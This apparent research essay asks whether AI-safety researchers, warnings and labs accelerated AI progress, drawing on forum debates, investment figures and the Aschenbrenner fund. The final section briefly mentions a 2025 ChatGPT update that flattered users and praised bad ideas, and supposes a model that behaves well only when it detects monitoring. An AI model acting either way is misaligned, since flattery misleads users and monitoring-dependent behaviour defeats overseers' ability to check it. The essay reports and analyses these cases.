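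The second of those advances partly corrected the 2020 scaling laws paper, which had led labs to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind worked out how to fix this, so a study of efficiency credits it with a large gain and treats the earlier advice as a mistake. Yet the earlier paper probably did more than the correction to speed up AI, because it gave labs a reason to spend money on large models. Measures of efficiency leave out that effect on spending, as well as most of what RLHF did to make models easier to use and sell.

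### Does helping to create a lab count as capabilities work?

One commenter argued to Ngo that safety researchers are a small share of the people advancing AI but a much larger share of the people making it safe. If so, their effect on safety probably matters more than their effect on capabilities, unless their research has no plausible way of helping. Ngo replied that this view might have been reasonable before Anthropic existed, and was much more reasonable before OpenAI did. He thinks the two companies account for a huge share of the past decade's progress and that both are closely entangled with safety researchers.

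The commenter thought the history had a simpler explanation, which was that most machine learning researchers used not to take AGI seriously. The safety community therefore did a fairly small fraction of all capabilities work but a much larger fraction of the work by people who believed in AGI, and so it helped create the labs. Now that many researchers believe in AGI, the commenter argued, one more person persuaded by a friend to work on safety should speed up AI progress much less. The commenter also acknowledged that Beth Barnes had predicted in 2021 that safety researchers would cause quite a bit of acceleration, and that her prediction seemed to have held up.

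Ngo replied that believing in AGI because it has become respectable is different from thinking for yourself about where AI is going. He worries that the independent thinkers work out what comes next, and that they or others then build it. For example, he said that most researchers who believe in AGI still don't take AI improving itself seriously, whereas people at Anthropic do, and that this helped Anthropic catch up from far behind. That may be true, but Anthropic also started with much of the team that had built GPT-3, so its success is weak evidence that its beliefs helped. Ngo also said that Barnes now underestimates how much her own organisation, METR, contributes to acceleration.

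He also answered that helping to create AGI labs is itself capabilities work, and that if this is counted, the safety community did a very significant fraction of all the capabilities work of the past decade.

Ngo is right that people who found a lab deserve credit for more than the code they wrote. But they can't get credit for the lab's whole output, because its engineers and investors contributed too. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic produced 40 percent of a decade's progress, and that founders, investors and technical staff were all essential to it. The three groups would have equal Shapley values, so the founders would get a third of the 40 percent, or about 13 percent of the decade's progress. If safety-motivated people did half of the founding, they would get about 7 percent, plus something for their work as investors and staff.

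These inputs are invented, but 7 percent is more than twice the roughly 3 percent from a headcount, so the commenter's estimate of a small fraction is probably too low. "Very significant" is harder to justify, because if creating labs counts as a contribution, it counts for everyone who helped create them. That includes Microsoft, Peter Thiel, and Google, which bought DeepMind and funded it for years.

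## Did warnings of catastrophe attract investment to AI?

The safety community may have accelerated AI more by talking about it than by funding it. Anyone who warns that AI could soon overpower humanity is also claiming that AI could soon be very powerful, and some listeners will want to own powerful AI.

People tend to conflate three versions of this charge. The first is that warnings persuaded founders and researchers to build AGI. The best evidence for that would be emails or blog posts from before they changed course. The second is that warnings make AI products look powerful to investors and customers. Testing it would require comparing how investors react to similar news with and without a warning. The third and harshest is that AI companies issue warnings in order to look powerful. Profits don't prove that intention, because an executive can benefit from a warning and still believe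 it.

### Altman's tweet and other people's reasons

The usual evidence that the warnings persuaded people is Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) gives the full tweet, dated 3 February 2023. Altman presented that claim as his opinion but was surer of a smaller one, that Yudkowsky "certainly" got "many of us interested in AGI". According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), he added that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize", which makes it more likely that he was teasing.

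Even if Altman was sincere, his tweet is weak evidence about the effect of warnings. Yudkowsky did DeepMind's founders a favour by introducing them to Peter Thiel, but the introduction was not a warning. He also founded his institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI and turned to its dangers later, so some of the people he interested in AGI may have been responding to his early enthusiasm.

Other founders name other influences. Shane Legg has credited Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a mostly cheerful book of forecasts, and Greg Brockman has credited Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines. Elon Musk is the clearest case of someone who invested because of a warning. He put money into DeepMind after Demis Hassabis frightened him, though Hassabis was already building AGI when he gave the warning.

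Many people heard the warnings and did nothing. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj recalls that the journalist Dylan Matthews heard at a 2015 effective altruism conference that AI might cause a catastrophe, and dismissed the idea as weird. henryaj thinks the people who took it seriously did the damage, partly by discovering scaling laws, without which nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. He admits that all this might have happened anyway.

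Ngo, too, writes in *What just happened?* that the 2020 scaling laws paper did a lot to alert academic researchers to the possibility of AGI. But the paper reported measurements, which researchers could act on even if they thought talk of extinction was silly. It therefore counts as acceleration by safety-minded people through their research rather than through warnings of catastrophe.

A fair count would also subtract the people whom warnings deterred from building AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio moved into safety research. Nobody knows how many younger researchers chose not to work on capabilities because of the warnings. Warnings probably helped persuade a few very influential people, including Altman and Musk, to enter the field, but the net effect of warnings on the number of people building AI is unknown.

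### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group co-founded by Max Tegmark, published a letter asking labs for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of the leading labs signed.

Investors were already putting money into AI by then. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Microsoft indicated in January 2023 that it would invest still more in OpenAI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, responds to the claim that talk of extinction drives investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT led people to invest and the rush of investment made people worry. For 2023, the order of events fits this explanation better.

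Timing can also be misleading evidence of what attracted investors. Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out. But its shares had jumped 24 percent five days earlier, because the company had forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion, roughly 50 percent more than analysts expected.

Pitches to investors and investors' own statements that year also point mostly to profit as the motive. In a pitch that leaked in April, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was backing AI start-ups although he despised the warnings, so he, at least, didn't need fear as a reason to invest. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) describes him as furious at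 the "doomer" movement.

The warnings reached business customers. In a June 2023 Yale survey of 119 chief executives, 42 percent said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. That belief could have led them to spend more on AI or less, and the figure does not show which.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) comes closer to the question but does not test it directly. It sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk into types and tests whether stocks that move with each type of news earn different average returns. Investors earned extra for holding stocks that rose and fell with one type of news, a pattern called a positive "price of risk". Those articles covered executive orders, state laws and companies' voluntary safety commitments, so investors may have been reacting to policy. A higher return for investors is also a higher cost of capital for the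 company, so for these stocks, this is, if anything, slight evidence against the idea that risk news makes it easier to raise money.

### Claude Mythos and the software sell-off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of security flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use it, among them Microsoft and Apple. It said this was to give defenders time to harden their systems, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026).

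Investors reacted to Anthropic's announcement by selling software shares. Capital Brief called the phrase "too dangerous to release" "a lovely piece of marketing copy, if you can get it". The sell-off suggests that investors believed Anthropic about what the model could do. It is much weaker evidence that the warning persuaded them, since Anthropic announced the danger and the discoveries together.

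CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won't 'Reshape Cybersecurity'* points out that cybersecurity stocks had also fallen in February, when Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool it meant to sell. If investors panic in much the same way over a product launch, calling a model dangerous may add little to the effect of calling it capable. Two events are too few to settle the question, and investors may have been more nervous by April.

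Falling software shares are not investment in AI, either. Anthropic's own shares didn't trade publicly in April, so no daily price shows how its investors judged the announcement. Customers may have mattered more than investors. The restricted release gave the model to about 50 large organisations that could afford to buy a lot of it, but Anthropic must have lost some revenue by refusing to sell it more widely.

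Critics had raised the same suspicion in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse and they called it a publicity stunt. Two months later, a demonstration of what an enlarged GPT-2 could do helped win over Bill Gates, but it might have impressed him just as much if OpenAI had never mentioned danger.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, is the best evidence for the view that alarming forecasts attract investment. He had just lost his job at OpenAI, and The Free Press says he wanted to warn people about the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that he also wanted governments and investors to realise how soon AGI might arrive, and that he launched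 a hedge fund of the same name at about the same time. On a podcast he said that if markets fully believed in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

Some investors have said the essay influenced them. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, found it "provocative", put his own money into the fund and became an adviser. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 caused a panic in January 2025, a large technology fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

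This is real evidence of influence on investors, and such evidence is otherwise scarce. But the investors were responding to a forecast of rapid progress and large profits. None of those Goldman quotes mentions the chance of losing control of AI as a reason to buy. An AI governance expert also told her that the essay repackaged ideas already common inside the labs, so investors would probably have heard the forecast from someone else before long.

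Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, managed $1.5 billion by October 2025. Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* puts it at $13.7 billion in early 2026. Reports of its size before the crash of July 2026 range from more than $20 billion to a peak of $45 billion. The fund then lost money on AI stocks it had bet on with borrowed money, and the banks that had lent to it pressed it. Semafor reported that it sold its public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel. By 6 August it had made a new $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026).

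Much of this money did less for AI than one would expect from the totals. The fund began by trading listed shares. When it buys a share from another investor, the company gets no money and benefits only if a higher share price helps it raise money later. The fund also bet heavily against chipmakers in early 2026, while adding to its bets on other suppliers of computing power and memory.

Situational Awareness's private investments are more likely to have paid for new work. According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, the fund managed over $10 billion by November 2026, mostly in private companies, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. That figure is the stake's current value, not the amount Anthropic received, and Anthropic received nothing for any shares the fund may have bought from earlier shareholders.

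Former colleagues were angry about the fund well before it reached that size. Some safety researchers told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. A former strategist in effective altruism complained that the "race to AGI" he promotes becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that with a fund the size of his, "you're meaningfully providing capital". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, was more worried that people in Washington who want to speed up AI could use the essay, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Sholto Douglas, a friend of his at Anthropic, defended the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to earn credibility in finance by betting on his own beliefs.

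By November 2026, Aschenbrenner was writing at the same length for investors alone. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter of more than 160 pages that also reports a 65 percent loss for the third quarter. The fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September, but it isn't taking new money for now, so the letter can't have raised much directly.

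*AI 2027*, the other famous forecast of the period, is a story in which AI automates its own development and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who run a non-profit rather than a fund, published it in April 2025. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Investors probably read it too, but unlike Duncan, none is on record as having acted on what they read.

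### Do companies warn in order to sell?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and only calls the results bad. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray", the overblown idea that Meta can make people buy almost anything. Advertisers and investors will like that idea, even if activists find it sinister.

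Vinsel faults the critics, who may have nothing to sell. He can be right about them even if no company planned it. In a 2024 essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that researchers study hyped technologies that few people use yet instead of those already hurting people. That complaint now applies much less to language models, which are very widely used.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss, because either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. This explains why an executive might prefer the subject to, say, working conditions. But it overlooks the policies that people who fear extinction ask for, such as a ban on training larger models, which would hurt investors'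 returns long before any extinction.

Many warnings came from people who were selling something. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over 'potentially scary' A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman tweeted about the dangers of coming systems in February 2023, when Microsoft had just promised OpenAI more money. Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, though his more likely ulterior motive was to slow his rivals down. Andreessen similarly suspected other executives of wanting rules that would keep competitors out. Both suspicions assume that the warnings might reduce investment in somebody's AI, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that warnings are advertising.

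Many of the people who warn have no product to sell, though. Yudkowsky wants the labs shut down. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* treats such agreements as a sign that OpenAI was trying to restrict talk of harm in general, not to exploit talk of extinction. This is a fair objection to the crudest version of the charge, but a company might welcome its chief executive's warnings about future models and still silence a former employee's complaints about its conduct today.

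Private messages are better evidence of motive than tweets, but even the emails in *Musk v. OpenAI* can't establish the founders' motives, because several were sent to Musk, who was funding the lab. No such emails are available for the 2026 announcements, so the claim that Anthropic called Mythos dangerous in order to sell it remains a guess.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Loi and colleagues also object that imagined catastrophes draw attention and money away from the harm AI does now. This is separate from the claim that warnings attract investment, since they could do either without the other. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the objection in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present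 harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that this doesn't show how warnings affect research funding or regulators' priorities. A trade-off may be more likely in funding, because the same grant can't be spent twice.

### How to measure the effect

No published study seems to have measured whether warnings of catastrophe raise investment in AI, but a fairly cheap experiment could. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four texts to read. One came from *Situational Awareness*, and another was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Researchers could randomly assign texts to professional investors in the same way and give them real money to allocate.

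Those four texts differ in author, subject and vividness, so a better test would use four versions of one company announcement: one with an impressive result, one with a warning, one with both and one with neither. If investors put in more money after reading the version with both than after reading the version with only the result, the warning attracted the extra money.

An experiment can't show how warnings affected investment in 2023 or 2026, but share prices might. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses an event study, which compares prices just before and after a piece of news. AI news can move prices, as when Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day over news about DeepSeek. To isolate the effect of warnings, a researcher would compare announcements that included a warning with equally impressive ones that didn't. But there are few of either, and the most important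 labs have mostly been private and so had no public share price. It might be more promising to check whether AI start-ups raised less in the months after warnings that got little coverage because a bigger story happened to break the same day than in the months after warnings that made the front page.

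## By how many weeks, months or years did safety-linked actors advance AI?

Most published estimates of acceleration come from forum comments written in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and range from under a week to about five years. Only one exchange includes the arithmetic behind its estimates, an argument between Christiano and Habryka about ChatGPT under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The largest figures come from comments under Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), which explained why their organisation had closed an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. Habryka had written that the safety community seemed to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", and readers asked how large it was.

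| Who and when | What is removed | What happens instead | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, early 2023 | The extra investment due to ChatGPT, 2 to 5% of the total | Investment grows as before from a lower level | 1 to 2 weeks, or under 1 if the increase lasts a single year | Rough calculation |
| Christiano, early 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | Not stated | 1 to 4 weeks | Judgement, informed by the calculation |
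| Habryka, early 2023 | ChatGPT | Not stated | 8 to 16 weeks | The same calculation with guessed weights |
| A critic of Anthropic, mid-2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI feels little pressure from rivals | 3 to 5 months, and growing | Intuition about product launches |
| An Effective Altruism Forum commenter, about 2023 | Effective altruism's work on AI | Not stated | Possibly "a couple" of years | Intuition |
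| A Lightcone commenter, 2023 | The community's influence on AI | Labs start up to ten years later, then catch up | Under 4 years | Argument about hardware |
| Another Lightcone commenter, 2023 | The same | Not stated | About 5 years on average | Intuition |

### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

Habryka first said that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this was far too high. He doubted that ChatGPT had added that much even to OpenAI's valuation, since investors were also paying for the image generator DALL-E, the coding model Codex and the upcoming GPT-4. He also thought that others would have made some of the same investments later, so he preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He then asked Habryka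 how much money he thought was going into AI in total.

Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 was $200 to $500 billion, with about $100 billion in start-ups and other new organisations and most of the rest inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could easily change by half from one year to the next, and that about half of that change depended on which products took off. Products could therefore account for a change of $50 to $125 billion. His figure of $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of this, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

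Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. Once he saw that $10 billion meant only 2 to 5 percent of the total, he was happy to accept it. He also improved the argument for it by pointing out that independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT would then have to explain only 1 percent of the variance, which is much easier to believe than 8 to 20 percent.

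They agreed about the effect on investment but disagreed about how much time it saved. Christiano thought that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. The usual conversion gives a similar figure, 5 to 11 days, if computing power grows fivefold a year. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, through investment or anything else, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

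Habryka made two changes. He counted each dollar of the $10 billion as three to five dollars, because he expected much more of this money than usual to go directly towards AGI. He also raised the estimate to account for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and for extra investment attracting still more. His final estimate was eight to sixteen weeks.

The weighting accounts for more of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates than the race does. It multiplies Christiano's investment figure of one to two weeks by three to five, which gives three to ten weeks, with a middle value of about six. Habryka's middle value is twelve weeks, so everything else Habryka added only doubles the result.

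It is also the assumption with the least support. Habryka said he had "randomly guessed" in the past that a dollar of AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. If that's right, and a fifth of all AI money goes to AGI research, the average dollar speeds up AGI 2.8 times as much as a dollar spent on applications, and money that goes entirely to AGI research gets a weight of 3.6. But if half of the new money goes to products, the weight drops to 2. Habryka expected most of the increase to be spent inside Google and across the wider industry, where a lot of it would surely go to products, so three to five looks high. A weight of 2 would give two to four weeks before adding anything for the race.

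In his defense, his original claim was about $10 billion of capabilities research, which is much less than all AI investment, and the weighting partly restores that meaning. He also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application.

Another commenter thought Habryka's totals were inflated. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries averaging $300,000, each would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest closer to $50 billion combined. A lower total makes ChatGPT look more important. If the total was $150 billion, Habryka's $10 billion was nearly 7 percent of it, equivalent to about 15 days at fivefold growth.

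Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his figures RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought RLHF made little difference, so his figure must be close to zero.

Habryka also guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total investment more than ChatGPT did. If so, GPT-3 should have advanced AI by more than eight to sixteen weeks, and safety-minded people had more to do with the decision to build it. Neither of them worked out a figure.

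### Anthropic's three to five months

In mid-2023 Holden Karnofsky, who is married to one of Anthropic's founders, argued in an online discussion that a successful and careful AI lab could reduce risk. A critic replied that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought AGI three to five months closer, mostly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. The critic thought hardly anyone else was near OpenAI's level, since Google had not been a serious competitor for months. Without Anthropic, the critic argued, OpenAI could have stayed comfortably at the level of ChatGPT for longer, and then at GPT-4 without add-ons such as its code interpreter, but now it would have to respond to Claude's ability to take in very long documents.

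Karnofsky agreed that the effect was to speed AI up, but thought it was a big leap to conclude that a product arriving some months early makes transformative AI arrive the same number of months early. OpenAI would have kept doing research while it held ChatGPT back. Companies already working on AI had enough money to go at close to full speed until GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without ChatGPT before it. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down.

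The critic answered that three to five months was, if anything, a lower bound, because earlier products bring in talent and money, and AI then speeds up its own development. Karnofsky couldn't see how moving a series of events three months earlier could move the last one by more than three months. He was right unless the early release also sped up later research. Some of the new talent and money may have done that, but the critic didn't estimate how much.

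Karnofsky also described two ways investment might respond to a product. Hype might reach its maximum at once, after which only time limits how fast people and money can enter the field. In that case, an earlier launch means an earlier boom. Or investment might depend on how good the visible AI is, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered once GPT-4 existed. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

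His argument also gives a rough check on the ChatGPT figures. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom on its own, holding ChatGPT back would have delayed the boom by at most fifteen weeks. Habryka's upper figure of sixteen weeks requires slightly more than the whole delay to last until AGI. Christiano's one to four weeks requires between a fifteenth and about a quarter of it to last. Since well-funded labs were already working at close to full speed, a figure closer to Christiano's seems more likely for the launch alone.

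Karnofsky gave no number of his own, but he said that he had been more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, and that after ChatGPT's release, another careful lab could do less additional damage.

### Investment since 2023

Everyone in these exchanges wrote before most of the boom. The commenter who doubted that four companies could each find a use for $50 billion may have been right about 2023, but Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Not all of that is for AI, but the total is more than the top of Habryka's range for worldwide AI investment in 2023.

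Christiano's conversion has held up well. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity grows by 2 to 5 percent in 6 to 15 days, close to his one to two weeks.

The fixed sum of $10 billion now looks doubtful. The effect of a one-off increase soon fades, so the advance of one to two weeks could last only if ChatGPT also raised investment by 2 to 5 percent in every later year. In 2026, that would be between $13 billion and $31 billion of the four companies' planned spending. An advance of eight to sixteen weeks would require a lasting increase of 20 to 44 percent in whatever inputs drive frontier progress.

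We can't tell from total spending which of these happened, because we can't observe what spending would have been without ChatGPT. Spending kept growing for years after the initial surprise wore off, as models improved and attracted more paying customers. That fits Karnofsky's second possibility, that spending follows what AI can do, somewhat better than the first. If so, ChatGPT's launch date mattered less than the decisions that made the underlying models so good.

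### Removing the whole community

The figures in years come from imagining that the safety community had never influenced AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested that effective altruism might have brought catastrophic AGI a couple of years closer by supplying money and talent to DeepMind and OpenAI. Another commenter asked which efforts this meant, and thought the case could be made but was far from easy. Perhaps nobody else would have thought seriously about AGI for decades, or perhaps someone much less concerned about safety would have started three to five years after Yudkowsky did.

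The estimate of three to five years is a guess about when a replacement thinker would have appeared, and AGI could have been delayed by much less. A third participant doubted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been needed to interest Elon Musk in AI. As a student, more than twenty years before the book came out, Musk had listed AI among the five things he thought would most affect humanity's future. He might have started a lab anyway, perhaps one with no concern for safety.

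The most carefully argued estimate is from a commenter under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, who had the impression that Habryka believed in a speed-up of more than a decade. The commenter agreed that safety-minded people had helped AGI companies start early, and that these companies had made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, but argued that demand from video games would still have funded better graphics chips. As the chips got cheaper, more people would have tried larger models, until one of them persuaded investors. The commenter, who used to tinker with fringe AI ideas for fun, expected that they would have been one of those people.

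If AGI research had started later, progress would have been even faster than it was in reality, because the chips needed for rapid scaling would already have existed. So even if the community had given AGI research a ten-year head start, the commenter expected a world without the community to reach AGI less than four years after ours, which would allow for one or two more generations of hardware. The argument assumes that most progress came from trying things on better chips. If progress needed a long chain of ideas, each building on the last, a late start would delay AGI much longer.

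A second commenter was "very angry about what happened" and thought that the speed-up was about five years in expectation, but didn't explain why. If AI would already be five years behind without the safety community, the world of December 2026 would have the AI of December 2021, before OpenAI released InstructGPT. The earlier estimate that a model like GPT-3 would have come ten months to more than two years later without OpenAI doesn't rule this out, because removing the entire community also removes DeepMind. But for the total to reach five years, the delays from removing each lab would have to add up and persist even though cheap chips would help other developers catch up. A couple of years is easier to defend, though it is also a guess.

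In a reply that appears to be his, Habryka called an expected speed-up of a decade "quite extreme" and put the chance of more than ten years at about 3 percent. His reason was much the same, that hardware would become cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try. Another person, who had helped revive LessWrong in 2017, was surprised to see figures as low as five years because they had thought people meant 10 to 40. They wouldn't have given up the site's whole history, including its account of the alignment problem, to get five years back.

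### Why the figures don't add up

The estimates of weeks for ChatGPT, months for Anthropic and years for the community overlap, so adding them would count some of the same acceleration more than once. The critic's three to five months for Anthropic come mostly from the earlier release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they already include part of what Christiano and Habryka were estimating. The estimate for the community may include both of the others, since without the safety community there might have been no Anthropic or OpenAI, and therefore no ChatGPT.

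Ranking the figures from cautious to alarmed is no better, because they estimate the effects of removing different things. Somebody could agree with Christiano that ChatGPT's release advanced AI by two weeks and also think that the community as a whole advanced it by five years. If OpenAI had cancelled the launch, it would still have had its staff, models and rivals, whereas the company might never have been founded without the community.

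The estimates also describe different parts of a distribution. "Five years in expectation" is an average over many possible histories, and unlikely but extreme ones can raise it a lot. A 3 percent chance of a speed-up of more than ten years adds at least 0.3 years (about sixteen weeks) to the average, which is as much as Habryka's highest figure for ChatGPT. Someone who thought the most likely speed-up was six months could still give a much longer average.

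### Judgements without a number

At the end of April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and a few months after he left OpenAI, Christiano answered readers' questions in *AMA*. He argued that even if he tried full time to push AI forward, he would be "a small part of that effort", whereas he did a much larger fraction of the safety work that people would miss if AI came sooner. Another reader asked him to suppose that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and to explain why. He listed five possible explanations in rough order of plausibility, with alignment work hastening dangerous AI last.

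Beth Barnes objected to the first argument. She reasoned that if the safety community was broadly right about AI, it was probably right about important aspects of how AI would develop that other researchers had wrong. Its members might therefore contribute as much as a much larger part of the field. She thought Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everybody else. Her comment gave a reason to expect acceleration but no number of weeks or years, so it can't be scored as an accurate forecast of the amount.

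Some invented numbers illustrate how far her argument could go. Suppose safety researchers are 1 percent of the field, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, and effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. Their permanent presence then brings AI forward by about one day if they are as productive as everyone else, and by nine days if each is worth ten ordinary researchers. If effective compute only doubled every year, the figures would be five days and seven weeks.

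So even on generous assumptions, better foresight among ordinary researchers accounts for far less than five years of acceleration. An estimate in years has to depend on a few people changing what a whole lab did, as Dario Amodei did when he pushed for GPT-3, or on the lab existing at all. Barnes's argument is much stronger for those decisions, because being right about scale mattered most where someone could act on it with thousands of chips.

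Ngo thinks the community's share of capabilities work was very significant but doesn't convert it into time. The LessWrong writer Raemon is similarly cautious in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, and thinks Anthropic's current work shortens timelines "at least a little", mainly by making OpenAI hurry. Raemon thinks Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably shortened them significantly, but doesn't know of Anthropic revealing much about reasoning models until OpenAI and DeepSeek had already shown others how to build them.

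Raemon is more confident that Anthropic made the race worse than that it made AGI come sooner, because one more lab openly aiming for AI that improves itself makes the goal seem more real to other companies and countries, and may lead them to compete with more hostility. Habryka likewise said that his greatest worry about ChatGPT, beyond the lost weeks, was that it had brought in more competitors. He expected regulation to be much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Another commenter suggested that the two companies might welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals more, and that a run of alarming products might make the public want such rules.

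## Would firms have made their AI as safe without the safety community?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and praise even terrible ideas. People mocked it online, and OpenAI started withdrawing it within days. The fix didn't depend on anyone fearing human extinction, because companies have good commercial reasons to fix faults that customers, courts and reporters can see. The replaceability test, which makes safety researchers look less guilty of speeding AI up, can therefore also make them look less useful. But companies have weaker reasons to work on faults that are hard to see, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being monitored.

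A commenter under *What just happened?* argued that today's AI could hardly exist without alignment work, because a company that can't align a model can't ship it without being sued, arrested or regulated, and then has less money to build the next one. If that's right, firms would have done much of the work themselves. Sam Marks of Anthropic partly agrees, saying that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and that a company could often reassign researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety to fix them.

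### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI, or allow its release, until somebody solves it. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they may well go ahead anyway. A chatbot that helps terrorists make weapons is a legible problem. Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the worry that AI must be competent at philosophy before people can rely on it for safety research.

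Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative value. If leaders won't release an AI until a problem is solved, solving it sooner mainly brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait until somebody does. A project can turn from helpful to harmful once everyone understands the problem, and Dai wants researchers to move on when that happens.

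Raemon argued against Marks that companies eventually have an incident that forces them to take a fault seriously, and that they then have about the same amount of time to fix it whether or not safety researchers had sped up the field. The researchers could instead have changed how many years people spent on the harder problems before the incident. Raemon allows for exceptions, such as effects on company culture, but expects commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless" by default.

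Raemon's argument works only if companies have enough time to fix a fault themselves, or if the world delays dangerous AI until they do. For example, suppose a fault takes three years to fix, companies notice it in 2024, and AI becomes dangerous in 2028. The companies would finish in 2027 on their own, so a researcher who started in 2020 would spare people some trouble but wouldn't make 2028 any safer. If the early fix also helped to sell AI and brought the danger forward to 2027, everybody working on other faults would lose a year. But if the fault takes six years to fix, the companies would finish in 2030, two years too late, and the researcher's early start could prevent a disaster.

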